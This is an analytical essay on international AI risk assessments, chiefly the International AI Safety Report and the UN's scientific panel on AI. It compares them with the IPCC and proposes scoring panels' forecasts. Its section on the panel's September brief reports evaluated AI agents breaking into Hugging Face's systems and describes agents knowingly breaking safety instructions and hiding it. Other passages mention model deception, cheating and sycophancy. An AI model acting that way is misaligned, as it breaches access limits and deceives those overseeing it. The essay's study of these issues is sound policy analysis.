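Dobbe, who studies the safety of software-based systems at Delft University of Technology, published the most detailed criticism of the first edition a week after it appeared. Engineers in his field treat safety as a property of a whole system, including the people who operate it, the organisation around them and the rules they follow. A model that gets 99% of drug doses right might be safe in a hospital where a pharmacist checks each one and deadly in an app where nobody does. On this view, testing a model alone can show that it is reliable but never that it is safe, and general-purpose models are the hardest case because people may use them for anything. Dobbe also complained that the writers had not explained how they chose which risks to include, and noted that they had endorsed the system approach in one chapter but left it out of the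 executive summary.

The writers responded partly by involving critics. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer for 2026, and Shalaleh Rismani, one of the core writers, had worked with him on analysing hazards in AI systems. They also added material on institutions and on how society can withstand AI failures, but they narrowed the subject to risks at the frontier of AI's abilities, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. They argue that analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is greatest, and that the UN's panel can cover the rest. This division of labour is reasonable, but it does not answer Dobbe's main criticism, which concerns how to study a risk rather than which risks to study.

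The opposite worry is that a report on emerging risks must be speculative. Bengio and colleagues concede that the evidence for some of these risks comes from laboratory studies, modelling exercises and theory. The most dramatic risk they cover is loss of control, in which AI systems act and no one can stop them, but they say that the systems of the time could not cause it. They also say that including a risk does not mean they think it likely. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he went further at the launch, saying that several concerns had been theoretical until the previous year, when models began to show early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of their situation. Those signs come mostly from tests, so they are a reason to study the risk but don't show how large it is. The writers could help by marking clearly which conclusions rest on observed harm and which on argument.

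The checks above support the complaint that the report is too cautious. For time horizons and FrontierMath, its figures implied slower progress than occurred. In the report's defence, its writers had to stop collecting evidence at some point, and test scores exaggerate what AI can do at work. But that exaggeration affects how much a score is worth and does not excuse a low forecast of the score itself. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range misled readers in much the same way.

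### Traces in policy

The writers time each full edition for a summit, but the summits have drifted away from AI safety. Governments held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley, then an AI Action Summit in Paris and an AI Impact Summit in India. In Paris, two weeks after the first edition came out, Britain and the United States declined to sign the closing declaration, even though Britain had commissioned the report.

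National institutes are also weak evidence of the report's influence. Britain announced its AI institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, before any of the report was written, and the institute now helps to produce it. The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024, months before the first full edition. Some governments circulate the findings. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025) names the country's panel member, lists Australian contributors and summarises the update for a domestic audience. It draws the mild conclusion that governing AI needs more work.

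The International AI Safety Report's clearest link to legislation is in California. In 2025, a group of academics advising the governor published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which used the first edition's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. That September, the legislature cited the group's work in the law requiring large AI developers to publish their safety frameworks. Rishi Bommasani helped write the international report and also worked on the Californian one, so he may have brought the ideas with him. Lawmakers had been trying to regulate the same companies since 2024, so the report probably helped them describe and defend the law more than it gave them a reason to pass it.

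## The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, or UN AI Panel, has a broader base than the International AI Safety Report, which one government commissioned and one scientist is responsible for. The UN General Assembly, where all 193 member states have a vote, created the panel and appointed its 40 members, though the United States voted against the appointments. Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a Philippine journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. No government can change what the panel writes.

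### A quiet resolution and a contested vote

In September 2024 the UN General Assembly promised, in the Global Digital Compact, to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Negotiators took almost another year to agree on the details, which are in the Assembly's resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Each year the panel must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report on existing research into AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, and it may add shorter thematic briefs. Members serve in their personal capacity for three years. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, with at most two from any country or employer and none from the UN's staff. The two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, brief the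 Assembly up to twice a year and present the annual report at the Dialogue.

The resolution confines the panel to non-military AI. In a June 2025 draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), "non-military" described only the Global Digital Compact, but the United Nations draft of 17 July applied it to the panel's own activities. The panel therefore leaves out autonomous weapons and military chemical and biological misuse. For example, it can assess whether AI would help a terrorist make a pathogen, but not whether it would help an army do so.

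The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States let it pass, but according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, it demanded a recorded vote the same day on a text about cooperation with a group of former Soviet republics and cast the only vote against that text.

Secretary-General António Guterres selected 40 people from 37 countries out of more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. In February 2026 the United States requested a recorded vote on the appointments, which the General Assembly approved by 117 to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*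 (2026) reports that American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. Another 72 countries did not vote, so the 117 in favour were about 61% of the UN's members.

The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records objections from the United States and Ukraine. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and urged the UN to keep to peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. As with the US withdrawal from the IPCC a month earlier, the complaint concerned the institution rather than any scientific claim. Two of the panel's 40 members are American. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to its Russian member, who it said had close links with state institutions and a management role at a leading state-owned bank.

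### Why governments do not approve the text

| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who belongs | 195 governments, with hundreds of volunteer authors | A writing team, with advisers whom governments nominate | 40 people whom the General Assembly appoints |
| Who settles the text | Authors, then governments line by line for the summary | The chair | The 40 members |
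| How often it reports | Every five to eight years | Yearly | Yearly |

Oweke, who negotiated for the 134 developing countries, describes the talks from their side in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. These countries wanted a limited way for governments to guide the panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating its members. Richer countries "fervently opposed" any channel for government influence, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently put scientific independence first. The richer countries got most of what they wanted, because the panel has no plenary of states like those that run the IPCC and IPBES. Developing countries got geographical balance, a co-chair and regular briefings for the General Assembly.

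Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) had suggested a compromise in *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. Under their plan, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), an advisory council could amend a report's wording by a two-thirds vote and would approve the final text by consensus or, failing that, by the same majority. This would have prevented a single country from blocking a sentence, as happened to the IPCC in Berlin, but a large enough bloc could have voted down a finding it disliked. The final resolution includes no such council.

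At the launch of the panel's first report on 1 July 2026, Bengio gave his reasons for keeping governments out. According to the UN transcript, a journalist said that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change without success, and asked whether the new panel should make recommendations. Bengio replied that truth gets distorted when it mixes with preferences, and gave the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He said people who had seen that wrangling had advised a clean separation, leaving the science to the panel and the policy to the Dialogue.

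Governments also left the panel without rules of procedure, because they could not agree on any. At the IPCC and IPBES, the plenary decides how authors prepare reports, settle disputes and declare conflicts of interest. Oweke points out that the UN AI Panel's few officers must write such rules themselves, without guidance from the resolution. On the day of the vote, the British delegate urged the panel's members to agree on and publish how they would use evidence and handle differences of opinion. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no such account in the panel's first report.

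### Employers, donors and staff

Negotiators from rich and poor countries agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies, which pay for much of the world's AI research. Yet Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a big American technology firm. Including them has some merit because they know things about the newest systems that outsiders do not. The panel itself complains that government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. But readers cannot tell how these members' employers might affect what the panel writes.

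The resolution requires candidates to disclose their financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest and to keep the disclosures up to date, but it does not say that the public may see them. Tucker and colleagues note that the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database. The IPCC keeps them confidential but has a standing committee to review them. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its members' interests and set up a committee that can exclude a member from a topic.

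The panel has no budget of its own. The Assembly told the Secretary-General to provide staff "within existing resources" and invited voluntary donations, which donors must make public. The first report credits four donors with making the panel's work possible but gives no amounts. They are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund whose money comes from the technology industry. Tucker and colleagues say this funding is no evidence of capture, but they would prefer pooled contributions, so that nobody could connect a donor with a particular report. The critics and their publisher disclose that Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and that *Tech Policy Press*, which published the critique, has taken Omidyar money.

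Governments also wanted to protect the panel from the UN, whose agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations. Oweke writes that they did not want to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies and preferred to draw on several agencies. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from other agencies. The three people who help edit and draft the reports answer to the panel on content, and the panel says its findings do not need UN approval.

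### Forty scientists and a "broad consensus"

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report five days before the first Dialogue. The members had first met in March. They held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online meetings, and Ressa said at the launch that they wrote the text in about a month and a half.

They cover much more ground than the International AI Safety Report, including health, schools, farming, jobs, elections and children's rights. Much of the evidence suggests that the same technology helps or harms depending on how people use it. In a trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, those with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than those without AI, but worse on a later test. A version that gave hints instead of answers raised practice scores by 127% and reduced the harm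 to later test results. The language people use also matters. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

The members describe the text as a "broad consensus" and add that no member has to endorse every point. They do not say how many had to agree before a claim went in, or how they handled dissent. Ressa described a stricter test at the launch, calling the report "the minimum we all agree on" and "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The two accounts cannot both be exactly right. Ressa also said that 40 scientists who have to agree move towards the centre and away from the most alarming claim. Oppenheimer and others had criticised the IPCC's sea-level range for the same tendency. The panel still warns that weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", though the vague "may" probably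 made it easier for the members to agree on this.

The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreements, which it does best in economics. There it presents a forecast that AI will add less than 1% to productivity over ten years alongside a scenario of full automation in which output rises tenfold and wages fall sharply. Elsewhere, readers cannot tell which points the members disputed. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to present competing views side by side. They also want it to adopt calibrated confidence language, because it uses words such as "likely" without defining them.

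The haste shows in the executive summary, which is all that many ministers will read. It says that automated chemistry laboratories have sped up materials discovery more than tenfold, but the body of the report gives that figure for the amount of data they produce. The summary also says that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but the body gives that figure for the United States only and compares 2018 with 1940. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely for its later reports.

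Some passages also come close to recommending policy. The members call a move from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it "the most urgent governance shift required". They suggest that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres may help, and that a UN-based platform is a promising place for developers and governments to talk. These may be sensible ideas, but a government that already suspects the UN of overreach will notice that a panel created and staffed by the UN favours a larger role for the UN.

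### Where the panel declines to conclude

The panel lists seven subjects on which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions: whether productivity gains on individual tasks will add up across an economy, how AI will affect jobs, how much it helps people outside governments misuse chemistry and biology, its environmental harm, its supply chain, whether rules to govern it work, and its cumulative effect on people and societies. On biology, the members accept that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop a dangerous agent, but say that the size of the risk and the conditions in which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

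The panel does not always keep to these limits. Its chapter on evidence cites a study that found a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish research that found almost no effect. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different results under different institutions. But the results may differ because the studies looked at different workers and used different methods, and the panel itself says, in its list of gaps, that research does not yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

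The panel's general explanation for the gaps is the evidence dilemma, for which it cites the International AI Safety Report. Its bibliography lists that report twice, under different numbers. The panel and the report also have the same chair, so their agreement on this and other points is not independent confirmation.

### Trajectories without dates

The panel describes the future of AI in three stages. For the short term, it lists larger models, wide use of models that reason step by step, and early agents doing real tasks. For the medium term, it lists AI that understands cause and effect, networks of cooperating agents, AI in robots, mature tools for seeing inside models, and established governance. For the long term, it lists agents that organise and improve themselves, "exponential acceleration" of the technology, and AI deeply embedded in the economy.

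No stage has a date or a probability. The heading calls these "possible" trajectories, but they form a single path with no branch on which progress stops, and the journalist Le Poidevin reported that the panel "foresees" self-improving AI. At the launch, Bengio said that some researchers think AI has reached a plateau, and that although he saw no evidence of one, companies could stop making progress the next month. Others expect the trend to continue, he said, and many fear that AI will speed up its own development, so governments need policies that would work in any of these cases.

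If self-improving AI has not arrived by 2050, the panel can say that the long term is still to come, so only its order of events can turn out wrong. The panel puts mature interpretability tools and established governance before self-improving agents. That order is reassuring, but the panel gives no reason to expect it, and its main finding is that evaluation and governance are falling behind AI's abilities.

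### Three statements that could prove wrong

Most of the panel's warnings say that something "may" or "can" happen, so no event could contradict them. Others are specific enough to check.

The panel cites a study finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, and says that if this continues, agents will soon do work that takes programmers days or weeks. At that pace, task length should grow by a factor of 3.3 to 8 in a year, which the panel can check in its 2027 report. METR's November estimate of the doubling time, 3.6 months, is already slightly faster than this range.

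The panel also says that the gap between AI's performance in dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing. Researchers can test this by giving each new generation of models the same questions in the same languages. A better study of the models of early 2026 could also show that the claim was wrong when the panel made it. Developing countries have good reason to want the claim tested, because the panel uses the gap to argue for investment in underrepresented languages.

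The third statement concerns American total factor productivity in 2030. This is the part of economic output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. The panel reports a survey in which the median forecast was growth of about 1.2% a year by 2030, or 1.9 to 2.0% if AI advances rapidly, which comes to about 6% or 10% over five years. But the main text describes the 1.2% as AI's own contribution, while a footnote describes it as productivity growth from all causes. Official statistics will show the total, but nobody can observe AI's share directly, so the forecast is testable only if the footnote is right.

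All three come from other people's research, which it is the panel's job to assess. Tucker and colleagues object that the panel criticises developers for testing their own models and then relies on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The objection is fair for some of the benchmark scores but weaker for the task lengths, because METR, which measured them, does not build models.

### The September brief on losing control

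On 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel released an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. Its first report had come out less than three months earlier. During the summer, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

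*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the panel's summary of the brief, defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Bengio said that researchers had long warned of three conditions that could lead to loss of control (a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it), and that all three had now come together outside a laboratory. People did stop these agents, so whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on how strictly one interprets "reliably".

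The panel concludes that the incident's immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity. It adds a graver concern, that present training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It then examines how the same mechanisms could cause more serious harm in more capable agents. It does not predict severe loss of control, but it also does not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI will stay controllable.

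This is a better way to handle deep uncertainty than the undated stages in the July report. Investigators can check the account of the incident as more facts emerge, and readers are unlikely to mistake the possible futures for forecasts. The panel's announcement was less careful in tone than its description of the brief. The announcement said that the "traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling".

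Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, argue that the panel wrongly treated the breach as mainly a failure of the model's goals, when companies had failed to supervise their own test. They say the panel therefore neglected corporate liability in favour of technical fixes. The panel did say that somebody had overlooked basic cybersecurity, though the announcement does not identify them. One member, Qinghua Lu, also called for safeguards covering "both the AI itself and the system around it". Both explanations can be true, because poor supervision of the test does not explain why the agents behaved as they did.

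### Geneva and the argument over definitions

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Egriselda López, the Salvadoran diplomat who co-chaired it, told UN News (2026) that it was the first UN platform for discussing how to govern AI. Johnson (2026) reports in *When AI hurts people, who's to blame?* that on the second day, panel member Sonia Livingstone used the report's evidence on sexual deepfakes of children in a debate about legal responsibility. Delegates therefore discussed the panel's findings within a week of publication, much sooner than governments usually take up an assessment. But the Dialogue cannot make rules. It lasts at most two days a year, and its co-chairs write a summary.

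In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compares the panel's definition of AI with earlier ones. In 2019 the OECD defined an AI system as one that works towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped "human-defined" in 2023. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 at least says that a system is "designed" to operate with some autonomy. The UN panel mentions neither objectives nor design, and writes of systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio thinks this wording makes AI seem to come from nowhere and will make it harder for governments to hold anyone responsible. For example, the panel writes that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", a habit of flattering users, although companies trained them in a way that rewarded flattery and then released them.

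Salvaggio is right about the definition, and governments without their own AI experts may well copy it into law. The criticism applies less to the rest of the report, where the panel calls persuasion by AI "engineered, not inevitable" and says that private firms produced 91% of notable models in 2025 and make many of the decisions about training and release. Salvaggio approvingly quotes a line from the report that blames harm mainly on design and deployment decisions. The panel could fix the definition in its next report by adding a few words about who builds these systems and sets their goals.

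### What is due in 2027

At the July launch Guterres told governments "do not wait". On 23 November he called on them to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (November 2026). The panel had not recommended this, but his call will affect how governments see its work. The United States already regards the panel and the Dialogue as overreach, and a framework with oversight would go much further. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework.

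According to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page, its next annual report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. The members also plan briefs on subjects such as the environment, children's safety and whether governance instruments work. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue will hold talks among governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for governing AI.

The results will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact during the Assembly session that opens in September 2027. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel continues and under what conditions, although the current members' terms run until February 2029. Governments can rewrite the panel's mandate or let it lapse, but they cannot change its reports.

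## Which lessons carry over to AI panels, and which do not

People were calling for an "IPCC for AI" before either AI panel existed. The technology entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman argued for one in *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (2023), two weeks before the Bletchley summit. *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, an article on the OECD's AI website, describes the climate precedent. Climate scientists met in Villach, Austria, in 1980 and 1985, governments created the IPCC in 1988, and in 1995 the IPCC reported a human influence on the climate.

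Anyone who hopes AI can follow the same path is assuming that AI risk is a scientific question all countries share, that experts can agree on the answer, and that their agreement will lead governments to act.

### Do countries share one scientific question?

Some questions about AI, like those about ozone, have the same answer everywhere. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software can do so in Nairobi as well as in New York. But countries differ in how much risk they face and how much they will accept. Criminals can use AI against people who have never used it, so Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of the UN University goes too far when she writes in The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* that a country that has adopted little AI faces little risk from it. She also writes that some governments will accept more risk for the sake of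 innovation, and governments do want different questions answered. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* adds that deciding what counts as a risk or an opportunity is political.

The IPCC has the same difficulty when it assesses ways to cut emissions, but it can begin with a volume on physics, which governments dispute least. AI has no settled theory to put in such a volume. Nobody can reliably calculate a model's abilities from the computing power and data that go into it, and how much of each a company uses depends on its investors, rivals and government. Climate projections of how the planet responds to a given amount of greenhouse gas did well, but scenarios of what people would emit and build did badly. Most questions about AI in 2030 are more like the ones those scenarios tried to answer.

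Evidence about AI is also harder to get. Scientists detected undeclared CFC-11 production by sampling the air, without any factory's permission, but they need a company's permission to test a model it has not released. According to *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), companies hold much of the newest data on what AI can do and how people use it, and competition and legal concerns could influence what they share.

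AI also changes while scientists are writing about it. The International AI Safety Report is yearly, and about 14 months pass between one edition's evidence cut-off and the next edition's publication. At the doubling times the UN AI Panel cites, the tasks AI can complete would become four to eleven times longer in that period. The ozone treaty's schedule of reviews at least every four years would be far too slow for AI, but setting dates in advance for revising the numbers suits AI even better than it suited ozone.

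### Can experts agree?

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart, Bengio and colleagues doubted that the IPCC model would carry over to AI. The IPCC's latest assessment of the physical science had 234 authors from 66 countries and drew on 14,000 papers. Research on the risks of advanced AI was thin by comparison, and AI had no established discipline to act as a buffer against political interests. Ho and colleagues concluded that a politically representative commission might fail to build a consensus, and that smaller, nimbler advisory panels might do better.

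Experts still disagree widely about AI. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, notes that some expect AI to displace all human labour by 2027, while others see it as an important but normal technology. He replies that climate scientists also disagreed vehemently and reached consensus through sustained effort. But the atmosphere followed the same physics in 2020 as in 1990, so each year's measurements added to the same body of evidence. Tests of an AI model from 2024 provide much less evidence about a model from 2026.

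Bommasani is more persuasive when he argues that people who disagree about the future can still agree on how to measure the present. AI experts could probably agree on which tests are reliable, or on what existing models do when given a certain task, but they are much less likely to agree on how AI will develop. The UN AI Panel's 40 members agreed on a text within four months of first meeting, but partly by writing that things "may" happen.

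Another drawback of seeking consensus, which Bommasani acknowledges, is that it favours the expected outcome over the extremes. Critics made the same point about the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range. In AI, experts disagree most about the extreme risks, so a panel that prints only what everyone accepts will leave out what governments most need to hear about. AI panels could directly copy the IPCC's later solution, which was to show outcomes in which it had low confidence as a separate dashed line.

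### Does agreement move governments?

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole, and the climate convention before anyone had detected human influence on the climate. This contradicts Guterres's statement at the launch of the UN panel's first report, reported by Xinhua, that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand". It also contradicts Fournier-Tombs's claim that global technical consensus is a prerequisite for any global commitment on AI. Emissions kept rising even after scientists were nearly certain that humans were influencing the climate.

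Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, warn that it is "far from inevitable" that evidence will inform policy. Governments have already acted on AI without waiting for a panel. Tucker and colleagues list the EU's AI Act, China's binding rules on algorithms and generative AI, and a Council of Europe convention. They also describe how, in June 2026, the US Department of Commerce used an export-control directive to make Anthropic disable two of its models worldwide, and reversed the decision 18 days later. A yearly report can do little to inform decisions made that quickly unless officials already trust the people who wrote it.

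Some of the conditions that made the ozone treaty work also exist for AI. A few companies build the most capable models, just as a few companies made most CFCs, which makes rules easier to negotiate and police. But CFC makers expected to sell a substitute, and AI developers have none. The ozone panels reported to governments that had agreed when to review their limits and how to vote on changing them, while the UN AI Panel reports to a yearly meeting that cannot make rules. Even an accurate and unanimous finding about AI would therefore have less effect than the ozone findings of 1988.

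### What the designers borrowed

The earliest detailed design was *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*, by Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023). It borrowed the IPCC's separation of findings from policy but did not mention government approval of the panel's text. At first, the panel would only gather facts. It would estimate when AI might reach particular milestones and help create common measurements where none existed. It would also protect companies' intellectual property so that they would share detailed information.

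That last principle is also the design's main weakness. European governments accepted the acid-rain model largely because each could check the data, but outsiders could not check findings that depended on confidential information from the companies being assessed. Three of the seven authors also led or had led technology companies with a large stake in AI. Suleyman and colleagues did list funding, governance and the danger of politicisation as unsolved problems.

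Pouget and colleagues, drawing on a July 2024 workshop held by the Carnegie Endowment and the Oxford Martin School, argued that one body could not do everything, because including more countries makes a panel slower and relying only on peer-reviewed research excludes the newest results. They proposed two bodies. The UN would run a broad process like the IPCC's over several years, covering benefits as well as risks, with governments closely involved in the reports. Independent scientists would write a separate yearly report on the risks of the most advanced AI, perhaps hosted by the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes.

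Governments followed only half of this advice. They kept the narrow yearly report, but they also made the UN panel yearly and gave themselves no role in its text. There are now two yearly reports by scientists, which cover overlapping subjects, and Bengio chairs both. Neither process requires governments to accept a finding, and no other process does either.

The main objection to modelling a UN process on the IPCC is that the IPCC itself is struggling. Hadrien Pouget and colleagues conceded that later bodies had not matched its success and that politics increasingly hampered its work, and in December 2026 its members still had not agreed a timetable for their current round of reports. Pouget answers in *The Science of AI Is Too Important to Be Left to the Scientists* that "scientific independence is often a recipe for political irrelevance". The ozone panels are a counterexample, because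 government delegates had no part in drafting their scientific findings and governments acted on them sooner than on any IPCC report. Independence did not make these panels irrelevant because a treaty body was waiting for their results. Pouget's warning is more serious for a panel without such a body.

Morse and colleagues drew on aviation and nuclear energy as well as climate. The International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency each have a governing council of about 35 states that oversees technical experts. Following that model, their proposal would have the General Assembly elect 40 states to an advisory council. The experts would have no current ties to government or industry, and four working groups would publish twice a year.

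Under the council's two-thirds rule, 27 states could rewrite a finding and any 14 could stop the whole report. But Morse and colleagues also proposed letting a single state record its dissent in a footnote. This is better than what the IPCC offers its members, because a government could object in print without deleting the passage for everyone else. The UN AI Panel could allow such footnotes without giving anyone a vote on the text.

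Bommasani would start with scientists instead of states. He wants NeurIPS, the largest AI research conference, with more than 16,000 attendees in 2024, to organise the search for consensus. It would do this through a standing working group, a paper track, public debates, and surveys of researchers before and after each meeting. He suggests beginning with technical questions that delay lawmakers, such as which tests of AI models to trust, or whether the computing power used in training is a good way to decide which models a law should cover.

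Bommasani admits that NeurIPS depends heavily on AI companies for money. He thinks its existing conflict-of-interest rules are adequate, but they were written for judging papers, and companies have far more at stake in a law than in a paper. Governments would also have no reason to feel bound by a conference's conclusions. The surveys are the most useful part of his plan because they are cheap and show how opinion divides. Both AI panels could use them.

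### The case against any IPCC for AI

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market think tank, opposes all of these designs. In *Creating An IPCC For AI Would Be A Historic Mistake*, it argues that the IPCC exaggerates risk, pressures scientists to conform and lets governments fill author teams with ideological allies. CEI also fears that an AI panel could grow into a regulator that approves models before their release. CEI's Jessica Melugin wrote in a Fox News commentary that extreme scenarios had become part of the IPCC's standard projections.

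Melugin is right about the scenarios, since researchers treated a worst case as business as usual for years. But the record does not support the general charge of pessimism. The IPCC's temperature projections were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, its 2007 range for sea level was too low, and in the best-documented cases of interference, governments removed findings that embarrassed them. The fear of a regulator has some basis, now that Guterres has called for a global framework with independent oversight, but neither AI panel has any power over companies.

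CEI's other statement, *Ex Google CEO's Call for UN Organization Focused on Artificial Intelligence*, quotes Melugin as saying that global regulation underestimates progress. The International AI Safety Report did underestimate progress, in its figures for time horizons and mathematics. But faster progress also brings forward the dangers that CEI thinks such panels exaggerate, so such underestimates are a weak argument against having a panel.

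### Forecasters who keep score

Many of the claims AI panels make will prove right or wrong within a year. Unlike climate panels, they could therefore settle such arguments about bias by publishing forecasts and grading them, as others already do.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, ends each edition with about ten predictions for the next twelve months and grades the previous edition's. Of 69 graded predictions from the 2018 to 2025 editions, 33 (48%) were right, 13 partly right and 23 wrong. Giving half credit for the partly right ones raises the score to 57%. Through the 2024 edition, with the same half credit, the report did best on what AI companies would do, at 75%, and worst on geopolitics and investment, both at 38%, though it had made only four predictions on each.

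Most of the misses came from expecting things too soon. In 2018 the report predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war. This did not happen in 2019, but by 2022 chips were central to American export controls. In 2023 the report predicted that someone would spend over $1 billion training a single model within the year. This also happened, but later than predicted.

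The authors grade themselves, and counting every partial success as a full one would raise their score from 48% to 67%. They attach no probabilities to their predictions, so nobody can say whether 48% is a good result. They were almost perfectly calibrated if they thought each event had an even chance, but badly overconfident if they were 80% sure.

Epoch AI analysed a survey in which 421 people forecast AI's progress to the end of 2025.

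| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning engineering (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing faults in software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
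| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted the results of most ability tests well, and their larger errors there were mostly underestimates. They greatly underestimated revenue and overestimated public concern. The survey gave them a revenue figure that was several months old, but Epoch AI estimates that a current figure would have raised their forecast only to about $19 billion.

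These people were unusually optimistic about the speed of progress, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. If even they underestimated progress, a panel chosen to represent many countries and disciplines might underestimate it by more.

The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and 65% for models acting on their own. All three ratings rose. One can grade such forecasts with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability and the result, where 1 means that the event happened and 0 that it did not:

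(0.40² + 0.70² + 0.35²) ÷ 3 = 0.26

A perfect forecaster scores 0 and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so the median forecasts did slightly worse than always saying 50%. Three questions are far too few to judge the forecasters' accuracy, but the result agrees with Epoch AI's conclusion that forecasters predicted test scores better than effects on the world. Nobody could score a fourth question, about AI's ability to persuade, because OpenAI dropped that category from its ratings.

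### How a panel could score itself

Each year, a panel could write roughly thirty questions that will have answers before its next edition. Each question would need a date, a source that will settle it and a rule for what happens if the source changes. For example, the panel might ask whether METR will report a time horizon of more than 100 hours for any public model by a given day, and agree to drop the question if METR has replaced its tasks. Each member would give a probability in private, and the panel would publish the median and the spread next to a forecast that extends the past trend. People outside the panel would grade the forecasts, and the next edition would print the scores without changing the original questions.

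This would test the panel properly within a few years. Suppose it gives 80% to ninety claims over three editions. If it is well calibrated, about 72 will come true, and luck will rarely move that number by more than eight. If such claims come true only 65% of the time, the total will be about 58, which would clearly show overconfidence. But one surprisingly good model can raise every test score at once, and ninety claims would then provide much less evidence than ninety independent ones. The panel should therefore also include claims about jobs, accidents, prices and laws.

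The scores would not cover the risks that matter most, because nobody can grade an estimate of a 2% chance of catastrophe over ten years. A good record on questions whose answers are soon known is only weak evidence of good judgement about those risks, though it is better than none, and a poor record would be a strong reason for doubt. The same limit applied to the ice-sheet specialists who answered test questions before estimating sea level in 2100.

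### What it would cost politically

Publishing forecasts would give a panel's opponents a dated list of its errors. Even a well-calibrated panel will get some forecasts wrong, and headlines will call each one a blunder. The IPCC was criticized for years over one wrong date for the disappearance of the Himalayan glaciers. The State of AI Report can print 23 wrong predictions without harm because it has no mandate for governments to renew, whereas the UN AI Panel will soon need them to renew its own.

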